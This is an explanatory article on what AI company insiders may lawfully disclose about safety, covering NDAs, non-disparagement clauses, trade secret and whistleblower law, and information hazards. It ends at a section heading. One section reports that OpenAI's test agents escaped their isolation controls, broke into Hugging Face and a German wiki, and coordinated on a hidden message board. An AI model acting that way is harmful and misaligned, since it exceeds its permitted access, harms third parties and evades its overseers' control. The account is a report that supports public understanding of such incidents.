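# What AI company insiders may disclose about safety, and how hazardous details are kept back

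## What do AI insiders know, and which of it is confidential or hazardous?

An AI insider is a current or former employee, contractor or adviser of an AI developer who knows non-public facts through that work. Some of those facts concern safety, such as how a model performed on a test of weapons knowledge or which check a team skipped before a launch. Contracts, company policies and whistleblower laws determine which non-public facts the insider may disclose, and to whom.

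In 2024, news broke that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had pressed departing staff to sign away their freedom to criticise it or lose equity they had already earned. That June, current and former employees of frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that the companies hold a great deal of non-public information about what their systems can do and how well the safeguards work. In September 2025, California enacted SB 53, a law on frontier models that protects some employees who report dangers. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into the systems of outside companies. By early October, OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The company says the researchers mishandled sensitive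 information, and the researchers call that a pretext, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (KJZZ), a report by the American broadcaster NPR.

People arguing about such cases tend to confuse whether information is secret with whether it is dangerous.

### The contracts and laws that bind insiders

Technology companies often require staff to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids passing on confidential information. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the 2024 letter, defines "confidential" broadly in his commentary on it, *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He includes any non-public information about the company, such as internal discussions and facts about safety systems that give the company no competitive advantage. Intellectual property and trade secrets are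 a narrower category within this, covering information about how the systems work that another organisation could use to copy them. He defines a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it, and such an argument may or may not rest on confidential information.

Unlike an NDA, a non-disparagement clause forbids criticising the company even with facts that are not secret. According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, an explainer from the Institute for Law & AI, the papers OpenAI gave departing staff before 2024 contained both kinds of term. The non-disparagement clause would have barred former employees from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives, even on the basis of newspaper reports. OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the clause from future contracts.

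Trade secret law applies even to people who have signed nothing. Under the definition in the U.S. Code (2021), nearly any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has independent economic value because others do not know it. Anyone who wrongfully discloses a trade secret risks a lawsuit and in some cases prosecution. The Ninth Circuit's *23.16 Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, explains that facts an employee has merely memorised can also qualify if they meet the same definition.

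To be a trade secret, information must have economic value, which the jury instruction ties to another person who could profit from disclosing or using it. A training recipe clearly qualifies, since a rival could train a model with it. A memo recording that managers ignored a warning is a harder case, because it would embarrass the company but it is hard to see how a competitor would profit from it. Such a memo can be confidential under an NDA without being a trade secret.

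Whistleblower law, by contrast, forbids employers to punish people for certain reports, which lawyers call protected disclosures. An employee who suffers retaliation can usually seek compensation or reinstatement. But LawAI warns that a company can neutralise a whistleblower statute with a broad NDA unless the statute makes such agreements unenforceable. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce an NDA against a legitimate whistleblower, but a person deciding whether to speak can't know in advance whether a court will do so.

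### Rules by content and rules by recipient

These rules can allow or forbid a disclosure on two basic grounds: what the insider says (a rule by content) and whom the insider tells (a rule by recipient).

A non-disparagement clause restricts speech almost entirely by content, since it forbids criticism no matter who hears it. Under most whistleblower law, protection depends heavily on who receives the information. Since 2016, for instance, a federal statute has given immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. That immunity does not cover giving the same document to a reporter.

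SB 53 sets conditions on both who receives a disclosure and what it concerns. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the full text, lists the people whom certain safety staff may tell: the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over the employee, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or outside safety researchers. Staff must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act's transparency rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over one billion dollars in damage, from a single incident.

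Each method has a weakness. A rule by content can let the public hear a warning directly, but the insider must classify the information correctly, and even an engineer who knows a system well may misjudge what a stranger could do with a given detail. A rule by recipient removes much of that burden, since the insider can hand over the whole file. It also lets an official check the claim against the evidence, but it depends on that official to understand the file, keep it secure and act on it. SB 53 exempts the employees' reports from California's public records law, so a warning can reach the right official without ever reaching the public.

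The companies favour deciding what to share based on who will receive it. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from an industry body whose members include the large developers, calls for timely notice of actionable information to "the right sets of actors". The principle is reasonable, but it leaves open who chooses those actors.

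### Information hazards

Secrecy protects whoever holds the secret, but it may or may not protect other people. Much of the vocabulary for discussing whether it does comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause harm. Bostrom set aside lies and mistakes, though they also do plenty of damage.

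Three of his types matter most for AI. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. The idea that nuclear fission could power a bomb might be all the guidance a well-prepared physicist needs, and sometimes just demonstrating that something can be done prompts other people to do it. An attention hazard can arise even when all the relevant information is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has an enormous number of possible methods to consider, and experts who worry loudly about one of them shorten the search.

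This weakens two common defences of a disclosure. Information that was "already public" can still pose an attention hazard, and an insider who "only spoke in general terms" can still create an idea hazard. Leaving out technical detail is a good remedy for data hazards specifically.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if that information is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from another source. This exclusion concerns what models output rather than what employees say, but it rests on an assumption Bostrom rejected, that a fact already in circulation can do no further harm.

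Hiding information can also be hazardous, because an adversary who notices the attempt may conclude that the information is worth having. Bostrom gives the example of *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

He also sorted hazards by their effects, including whom they harm. An enemy hazard is the danger that an opponent grows stronger by learning something. A competitiveness hazard is the same danger from a competitor, who need not wish anyone ill, and an intellectual property hazard is the special case in which another firm obtains a company's know-how. Even a fugitive faces an information hazard, from his own point of view, when the police might learn where he is. So a company that calls a leak harmful may be telling the truth but mean only that the leak harms the company.

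Bostrom's "Information Hazards" catalogues the harms that information can cause. Bostrom explicitly declined to estimate how common or serious these harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of information. Calling a fact an information hazard therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should withhold it.

### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking abilities under reduced safeguards. During the tests, the models circumvented the controls that isolated them from the internet, compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, mainly from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI agent system had reached a limited set of internal datasets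 and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and its investigators connected the activity to the Hugging Face attack the next day. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July and added findings on 28 July. Hugging Face also published a longer post-mortem in late July. Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference on 5 August that the agents had coordinated through an improvised message board. On 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which states that the events did not affect OpenAI's customers' data. The same day METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the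 risk of losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis based on internal records that OpenAI had let them examine. They counted about 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages on the message board, and found that about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

### Six kinds of insider knowledge

Insiders' knowledge about safety falls roughly into six overlapping kinds. The table gives only the usual position for each, before any whistleblower law applies.

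| What the insider knows | Is it confidential? | Is it hazardous, and to whom? |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on safety culture | No, unless they carry non-public facts; a non-disparagement clause can forbid them anyway | To the company's reputation |
| Breaches of stated policy | Usually, under an NDA; seldom a trade secret | To the company; to the public if the breach leaves a security gap open |
| The fact and outcome of an incident | Until somebody publishes it | To the company; usually little to the public |
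| Measured capabilities and failure rates | In part | Depends on the subject; to the public for weapons and hacking |
| Model architectures and training methods | Yes, typically as trade secrets | To the company; to the public where the model itself is dangerous |
| Material that directly enables harm | Sometimes | To the public, and often to the company too |

**Opinions on safety culture.** Saunders (2024) told the United States Senate in September 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith that the people building artificial general intelligence, AI that could match humans across most kinds of work, would make responsible decisions by themselves. Rivals and attackers could not use that statement, but a senator could do little to verify it. Such opinions persuade people who already trust the speaker, and a company can respond by stating a different opinion.

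**Breaches of stated policy.** SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars, to publish and follow a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Because the framework is already public, an employee who reports a breach reveals only the breach itself. For example, an employee might reveal that a team deployed a model without finishing a required assessment. A broad NDA covers that fact, but disclosing it does not harm the public and gives customers and regulators something they can check.

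Security promises are the exception. The same frameworks have to describe how the developer protects its unreleased model weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who announces that the developer has neglected this protection also alerts thieves to the opportunity. The announcement is an attention hazard even if it contains no technical detail, which is a good reason to take such a report first to somebody who can fix the problem.

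**The fact and outcome of an incident.** A safety incident is a failure of an AI system or its safeguards that caused or could have caused harm. Insiders can know about one long before the public does. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and saw unpermitted internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or grasp what it meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarized the technical report as showing that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. On 17 July, after the break-in became public, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

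Disclosing the May observation in May would have posed at most a modest idea hazard. A statement that test agents had reached the internet without permission contains no method, though it could show other people that current models can do such a thing. OpenAI announced as much itself on 21 July, partly to show defenders what models could now do. An earlier disclosure could also have warned people who needed to protect themselves. Once Hugging Face knew of the intrusion, it was able to advise its users to replace their access tokens.

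In a second, clearer case, OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki site. According to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, the company reportedly knew for months and kept quiet until independent researchers exposed it. Nothing in that account suggests that disclosing only that the takeover had happened would have helped an attacker. The delay spared OpenAI embarrassment, with no obvious benefit to anyone else.

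Incident reports are not always safe to publish. California's legislature found that they may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response if released. The risk also depends on timing. Hugging Face gave only an outline of how the attackers got in, and published it only after closing that route. Publishing the same outline a few days earlier could have helped someone break in again.

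Insiders know their models' **measured capabilities and failure rates**, and some of these figures can explain a failure without helping anyone cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that 198 of the 898 tasks in its hacking test had never been solved by any of its models before the incident, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. This helps outsiders understand why the agents kept working on problems that may have had no solution, with some taking ever greater risks as they did.

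Biology is different because the same information can help both the people managing a risk and the people who would exploit it. A regulator needs to know when a model scores high on a test of help with weapons-making, but the score also shows which model to misuse. A safeguard's failure rate is useful to a careful customer and to anyone planning to get past it. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* acknowledges that publications on AI and biological threats can create significant information and attention hazards, and says that the Forum releases them only after careful expert review. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* proposes three tiers for test results, with some findings made public, some shared with trusted expert networks, and some kept private. The tiers are deliberately cautious and require high confidence before a finding moves to a wider audience.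 That seems sensible for biology, but the tiers draw on the thinking of the Forum's member companies, which also have commercial reasons to keep a bad result private. An outsider who sees only that a result is missing cannot tell whether it was withheld for safety or for commercial reasons.

**Model architectures and training methods.** A model's internal design and the way a company trained it are legally trade secrets. Leaking them is mainly what Bostrom calls an intellectual property hazard, in which one firm loses and another gains. But LawAI points out that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let competitors acquire secrets by hiring the people who know them, and might also help criminals or foreign powers reproduce dangerous capabilities. The more harm a model can do, the more a leak of its design or training methods threatens public safety.

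A model's design can itself affect safety. OpenAI has put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning since the incident. This works only as long as people can follow what a model is doing by reading that reasoning, a property called monitorability. If a developer adopted a design that made the reasoning unreadable, an employee could hardly explain the danger without hinting at the design, which would be a trade secret.

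**Material that directly enables harm** includes unpatched software vulnerabilities, model weights, and details that would help someone build a weapon. These are data hazards in the strict sense. There is little dispute that they should stay unpublished, because a general warning loses almost nothing by leaving them out. It is harder to say who has the right to keep them secret, because the developer often doesn't own them.

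### Dangerous facts that belong to nobody

Information can be hazardous without being a trade secret. During the July incident, OpenAI's models discovered flaws in another company's software. OpenAI had no product of its own to protect, but it reported the flaws privately to the vendor because other users of the software were exposed until it was repaired. OpenAI's review also found that its models had used publicly visible account credentials. A list of exposed credentials is not a trade secret, and in most cases no NDA would cover what anyone can find on the open web, but circulating the list would put every account on it at risk. Similarly, no one owns a pathogen's genetic sequence once a journal has published it, yet it could cause a lot of harm.

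An insider who asked only "does this belong to my employer?" would therefore wrongly withhold the months-old secret about the German wiki and could wrongly release the list of credentials.

SB 53 seems to reflect the difference between confidential and hazardous information. A developer may redact the safety documents that the statute makes it publish to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it, as far as the underlying concern permits, and keep the unredacted text for five years. In principle, a reader can then learn whether a missing passage would have endangered people or only helped a competitor.

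The redaction rule in SB 53 applies only to the frameworks and transparency reports that the statute requires. Nobody has to give a reason for leaving details out of other documents, such as OpenAI's incident report. Forlini compared that report with Hugging Face's post-mortem of the same break-in and found that the post-mortem contained code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems, while OpenAI's longer report was almost all prose and left out the instructions its researchers had given the agents. Those instructions might be commercially sensitive or useful to an attacker, or OpenAI may not have thought them important. The company did not answer her question about them.

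## What may insiders say in public about their company's safety?

An insider bound by a non-disparagement clause can face penalties for criticizing the company, even without revealing any secrets. Two such clauses led to public disputes, one at OpenAI in 2024 and one at Google DeepMind in 2026.

### OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, a share in the company's value that they earn, or "vest", by staying in the job. The exit papers that OpenAI (2024) sent to people who resigned included a contract called a General Release and a letter giving them 60 days to sign a release if they wanted to keep their vested equity. The release offered them nothing else in return. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reports that some employees had only a week to decide, with potentially millions of dollars at stake.

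Anyone who signed the release agreed not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory" statements about OpenAI to any third party in a way reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. The clause had no end date and no exception for true statements. Signatories also agreed not to share the company's "proprietary information" without written consent from its chief operating officer. The release defined that information to include policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". A former employee who said that OpenAI had stopped taking its safety reviews seriously could therefore have broken both promises. OpenAI could then have gone to private arbitration to take back the equity and recover its legal fees.

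Employees could show the agreement's terms only to a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and their immediate family, and were liable if any of those people talked. Kelsey Piper, the Vox journalist who broke the story on 17 May 2024, wrote that even acknowledging the agreement existed violated it, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a silent former employee had no complaints or had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online post that tracked who could speak freely, listed seven people who had publicly reported that the terms did not bind them.

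Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the seven, had refused to sign. He guessed that the equity he was giving up was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining OpenAI still applied, so his refusal kept him free to criticise the company but not to reveal what he had learned there.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and wrote that he had not known about the equity threat. Gizmodo reports that documents leaked to Vox, some with his signature, cast doubt on that. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles, it also promised to remove the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and to release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", that is, unless OpenAI had also promised not to disparage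 them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered most former employees.

These concessions were substantial, but they did not change the duty of confidentiality, with its very broad definition of proprietary information. Saunders also pointed out that OpenAI had not said whether it might bar its critics from ever selling their equity, which would make their shares in the private company worth little to them.

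### The limits that American labour law sets

The release still allowed employees to give information to government agencies. It also exempted "protected concerted activity" under the National Labor Relations Act, to the extent that employees cannot waive that right. However, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports that whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in July 2024 that OpenAI's agreements could penalise people who gave information to government agencies.

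Congress passed the National Labor Relations Act in 1935 to protect employees who act together over pay and working conditions, with or without a union. It does not cover supervisors. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks the law merely by offering non-supervisory employees a severance agreement with a broad ban on disparagement. The ruling overturned the Board's 2020 position, and a later Board could reverse it.

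The National Labor Relations Act is poorly suited to protecting people who warn about AI. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's broadcasts, because the leaflets did not mention the technicians' labour dispute. By that reasoning, engineers who jointly complain in public that launch deadlines keep them working through the night have a good claim to protection. An engineer who warns that the model could help somebody build a weapon has a much weaker claim, though the public has more reason to want to hear that warning.

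OpenAI has its headquarters in California, where the Government Code has since 2022 barred employers from using exit agreements to stop people from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, including conduct they have reasonable cause to believe is unlawful. OpenAI's release stated a narrower exception, for sexual harassment or abuse. California's Labor Code also forbids employers to stop staff from disclosing working conditions, but this protection does not cover trade secrets or other proprietary information.

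A developer can take a reckless risk with a model without breaking any law or mistreating its staff. None of these rules clearly protects an employee who discloses such a risk in public. In a letter supporting a proposed federal law on AI whistleblowers, 22 groups wrote that insiders' disclosures had often concerned "conduct that was dangerous but not yet illegal", according to Senator Chuck Grassley's office.

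### The four principles of the "Right to Warn" letter

The insiders who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* wanted companies to fill this gap voluntarily. There were thirteen of them, eleven from OpenAI and two with ties to Google DeepMind, and six withheld their names. They asked developers to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
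2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will let current and former employees raise such concerns with the public as well, so long as trade secrets and other intellectual property stay protected.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about a risk after other processes have failed.

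Saunders matches each principle to a class of information. The ban on non-disparagement clauses covers opinions and facts that are already public. The promise of open criticism extends to confidential information that isn't a trade secret. He imagines a company whose staff openly tell each other that it doesn't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee bound by a broad NDA could not repeat that outside the company, even though it reveals nothing about how the technology works.

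The fourth principle covers all confidential information related to a concern and, unlike the third, has no exception for trade secrets. If a model's internal design were the danger, the principle would allow an insider to describe that design in public as a last resort.

If a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with its board, regulators and an independent organisation, the signatories accept that an insider should try it before going public. Where no such process exists, they claim the freedom to go straight to the public. In either case, they accept that an insider should not release confidential information unnecessarily. Saunders gives the example of an employee who hears nothing within the 30 days her company promised for answering concerns, then speaks to a reporter and discloses as little confidential information as possible. He contrasts her with an employee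 who never tries the process and posts a rant that includes intellectual property.

If the company has not replied after 30 days, the process has clearly failed. The case is harder if the company replies on day 29 that it has considered the matter and disagrees, because the letter does not define failure. The insider would have to decide whether the process had failed or had merely produced an unwelcome answer, and the company would be tempted to call every answer a success. Saunders saw the danger that companies would design processes to keep everything quiet, and he wanted employees to be free to criticise the process itself, but that freedom doesn't settle whether the insider or the company is right.

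A more serious omission is that the letter protects trade secrets and discourages unnecessary disclosure but never mentions information that is dangerous to the public. Whether disclosure is necessary is a reasonable test for most confidential facts, but it works badly for something like a model's score on a weapons-making test. The score might be the best evidence for a warning, so an insider could publish it while following all four principles, even if publishing it were dangerous.

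The people behind the letter were very cautious about what they disclosed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo made only one specific complaint in the press coverage that accompanied the letter: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of OpenAI's GPT-4 model in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer suggests that the charges felt thin because the employees had signed agreements that forbade them to say more. That is plausible, but readers could not tell whether the insiders were holding back strong evidence or had little.

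### Google DeepMind's lifetime clause

Lifetime bans on criticism continued elsewhere after OpenAI's retreat. On 21 October 2026 Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, told the BBC that she had resigned from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, over the company's growing work for the armed forces of the United States and Israel. She criticised Google even though, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, she said that in principle she could not do so for the rest of her life.

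Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had quit earlier that month for similar reasons, posted the clause the same day, from a confidentiality agreement he signed in 2024. He wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. Kirsch has said that he raised the problem formally in September, in a protected disclosure, and that nothing changed.

Liguori's objections did not depend on inside knowledge. The projects she cited included a Pentagon deal announced in April and Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government that the press had covered for years. An NDA would have done little to restrict such criticism, which is why the non-disparagement clause mattered.

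After her interview, other British staff checked their own contracts, and some found the same wording. Dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that Google had recently updated its terms for new hires and removed the part of the clause that applied after employment ended.

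Neither step changes an existing contract. The executive's promise is also weaker than what OpenAI did in 2024, when it wrote to each former employee, giving them a document to rely on. Google made its promise in an internal discussion, and a later executive might take a different view. The promise applied only to people who leave, and the new contracts lift only the restriction that applies after employment, so neither gives current Google researchers more freedom to criticise the company.

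Staff replied that Google should remove the clause from existing contracts too, according to NDTV, citing the Washington Post's interviews with two current employees. British law voids such a clause so far as it would stop a protected disclosure (section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996). One of the two employees doubted that the ban was enforceable at all and argued that, if it wasn't, the clause was there "to basically intimidate people". Google may just have left old wording in a standard contract, but the effect on a cautious employee is much the same, since testing the clause means risking a lawsuit against one of the richest companies in the world.

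### What the companies' published policies allow

Of the five large American developers, OpenAI has published the fullest rules on raising concerns. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a group that supports insiders at AI companies, had sent OpenAI detailed criticism of an earlier version. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new version the most comprehensive among frontier AI companies.

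OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect "robust and good faith internal discussion, disagreement, and debate", and lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" among its examples of misconduct. Staff may always report concerns to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling OpenAI first. The main text does not mention employees who express a worry in public without revealing anything confidential, so it neither forbids this nor promises to protect it.

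OpenAI has partly met the requests in the "Right to Warn" letter. It accepts regulators as recipients of concerns and has created an anonymous reporting line, but that line leads to the company's compliance team, which decides whether to pass a concern to senior leaders or a board committee. No independent expert organisation is involved. The policy also sets looser rules for safety concerns than for misconduct. For misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally to give an update within 30 days. For safety concerns it sets no deadline, so an employee waiting for an answer would find it hard to tell when the process had failed. OpenAI says its review of a safety concern is not a formal investigation but a check on whether the right people are making the decision with enough information.

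An appendix on European Union law states that the law may protect disclosure to the media if, for instance, an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, or the insider reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public interest. This is fairly close to the letter's fourth principle, but it applies only in Europe. For American employees, the same document lists media leaks as misconduct. OpenAI invoked a related rule against the three safety researchers it dismissed in autumn 2026, accusing them of handling information "outside established company procedures", as quoted in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026).

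Anthropic has published a narrower policy for reports that it has not complied with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to AIWI, Anthropic treats raising such a concern internally as legally protected from retaliation, and promises to check its compliance through monitoring and internal and external reviews. AIWI could not tell what legal basis the protection had, or how the policy related to the company's other internal rules. Anthropic also had a general whistleblowing policy but kept it private, according to its survey response in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety.

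xAI gave the same survey the same answer. Asked a few months earlier why its policy was private, it had replied that the policy "only applies to xAI employees", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). That reason would excuse any company from publishing, and it overlooks people deciding whether to take a job there. As for Google DeepMind and Meta, The AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025) found in July 2025 that neither had published a policy. In answer to the dispute over its contracts, Google said only that staff can raise concerns with senior leaders through dedicated internal channels.

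Contracts mostly determine what staff may say in public, and the public sees those contracts only when somebody leaks or posts one. Outsiders therefore can't compare how the five companies distinguish an opinion from a leak.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a British researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. He accused both of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". He urged other researchers to demand different conditions and suggested that a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be necessary.

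His thread contained almost nothing that a competitor or an attacker could use. In the long version that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* printed in Turkish, he named no unreleased model, test result, breach of policy or undisclosed incident. The one incident he mentioned, the attack on Hugging Face, was already public. He based his claim that progress was not slowing on what he and his colleagues had seen, but he gave no figures.

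He did pass on some things outsiders could not have known. He wrote that executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press to sound sensible, but that he heard the same people express fear in private. At OpenAI, many had not really absorbed the risks. At Anthropic, people understood them well but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. Colleagues called the approach to self-improving AI "crunchtime" and "endgame", according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

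Those remarks count as confidential under the broad definition Saunders uses, which includes internal discussions. They were also what made the thread worth reading, since anybody can think AI is dangerous. So even a warning with no technical content may have to draw on private conversations to be persuasive, and a strictly enforced NDA could forbid disclosing them. Yet it is hard to see how repeating the remarks could endanger the public.

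According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw the posts. The warning also drew an unusual reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment science, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. He said that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Insider.gr adds that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He said the company was trying its best but was not on track to solve alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

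Hubinger's reply was in some ways more informative, because a senior employee was describing the state of the company's own work. It contained no technical detail either. The reply is the clearest effect of Coxon's resignation that the evidence supports. Crediting Coxon with the wider calls for a slowdown that month would be a mistake, because leading figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had already signed a statement in July about giving society the option to buy time.

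Coxon's posts didn't identify a specific fault that someone could fix, so readers could only decide whether to believe him. An early warning about OpenAI's test agents, given before the July attack, might have identified one.

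## Which disclosures of confidential detail does American law protect?

Coxon described no fault that a reader could check. An insider who wants to report a specific fault usually has to pass on confidential details, and the company can respond by firing the insider or suing over a breached NDA or a trade secret. No single American law blocks all of these responses. A federal immunity covers trade secret claims, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule covers confidentiality agreements, and two California statutes mainly cover retaliation. Each has its own list of permitted recipients, and none includes the press.

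### The federal immunity for trade secrets

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let companies sue over stolen trade secrets in federal court and also gave whistleblowers immunity for some disclosures. Section 1833(b), in the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, protects an individual from criminal and civil liability under any federal or state trade secret law. The immunity depends on whom the individual tells, how, and why.

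The insider must make the disclosure to an attorney or a federal, state or local government official. An older exception applied only if the agency had legal authority over the suspected violation. Congress removed that condition in 2016, so an insider who reports to the wrong agency keeps the immunity.

The disclosure must also be made in confidence. An insider may reach an official indirectly, for instance through a lawyer, but posting a document online where officials might read it would not qualify.

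The insider must act "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". Insiders don't have to be right, since the violation need only be "suspected". But a company could argue that someone who also wanted publicity, or a better severance deal, didn't act "solely" for that purpose.

Separate provisions let anyone include a trade secret in a court filing made under seal. An employee who sues over retaliation may also give the secret to her lawyer and use it in the case, as long as any filing that contains it is under seal. These protections don't cover how an insider obtained the material, so someone who broke into a restricted folder is still liable for the break-in.

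Employers must mention the immunity, or refer to a policy on reporting suspected violations, in any contract that governs how an employee, contractor or consultant uses confidential information. A company that leaves this out cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees if it later sues that person over trade secrets. The penalty is mild, and people who never received the notice may well assume that their NDA forbids any disclosure.

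The immunity has two large gaps. First, it blocks claims under trade secret law, but its wording does not cover claims for breach of contract, and it does not stop a company from firing the insider. Second, it requires a suspected violation of law. If a developer runs a reckless test that no law forbids, an insider who gives an official a trade secret about the test has no immunity, however serious the danger.

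An insider who discloses a trade secret is less likely to go to prison than to be sued. The main criminal offence carries up to ten years in prison, but it requires intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner. A prosecutor would struggle to prove that intent against an engineer who gave a document to a regulator without being paid.

### Reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission

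The SEC enforces the laws on what companies tell investors. Its Rule 21F-17, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations* in the Code of Federal Regulations, forbids impeding an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities law violation. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding. The rule exempts only certain agreements about the legal representation of a client and makes no exception for trade secrets.

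It therefore complements the federal immunity. An insider who reports a possible securities violation to the SEC in confidence can answer both NDA and trade secret claims. The rule also isn't limited to employers and employees. According to the National Law Review, at least one federal court in New York has rejected the argument that the SEC exceeded its authority by applying the rule to any "person". The law firm Kramer Levin's note *SEC Whistleblower Protection Rule Not Restricted to Employee Whistleblowers* adds that the SEC can pay people whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, and that whistleblowers may sue employers who retaliate.

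In 2024, according to LawAI, lawyers for current and former OpenAI employees complained to the SEC that the company's NDAs broke Rule 21F-17 because they didn't exempt reports to the SEC about securities violations. OpenAI's exit release that year did have an exception for government agencies, so the complaint was presumably about the company's other agreements, or about whether the exception went far enough. A threat to enforce an agreement is enough to break the rule, so the complaint didn't depend on OpenAI having sued anybody.

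The SEC can help with AI safety only when a danger also involves a possible securities violation. For example, a developer that skipped its safety tests might have committed a violation if it told investors it had finished them. If it said nothing false to investors, it probably hasn't, even though its model is just as dangerous.

### California's general whistleblower law

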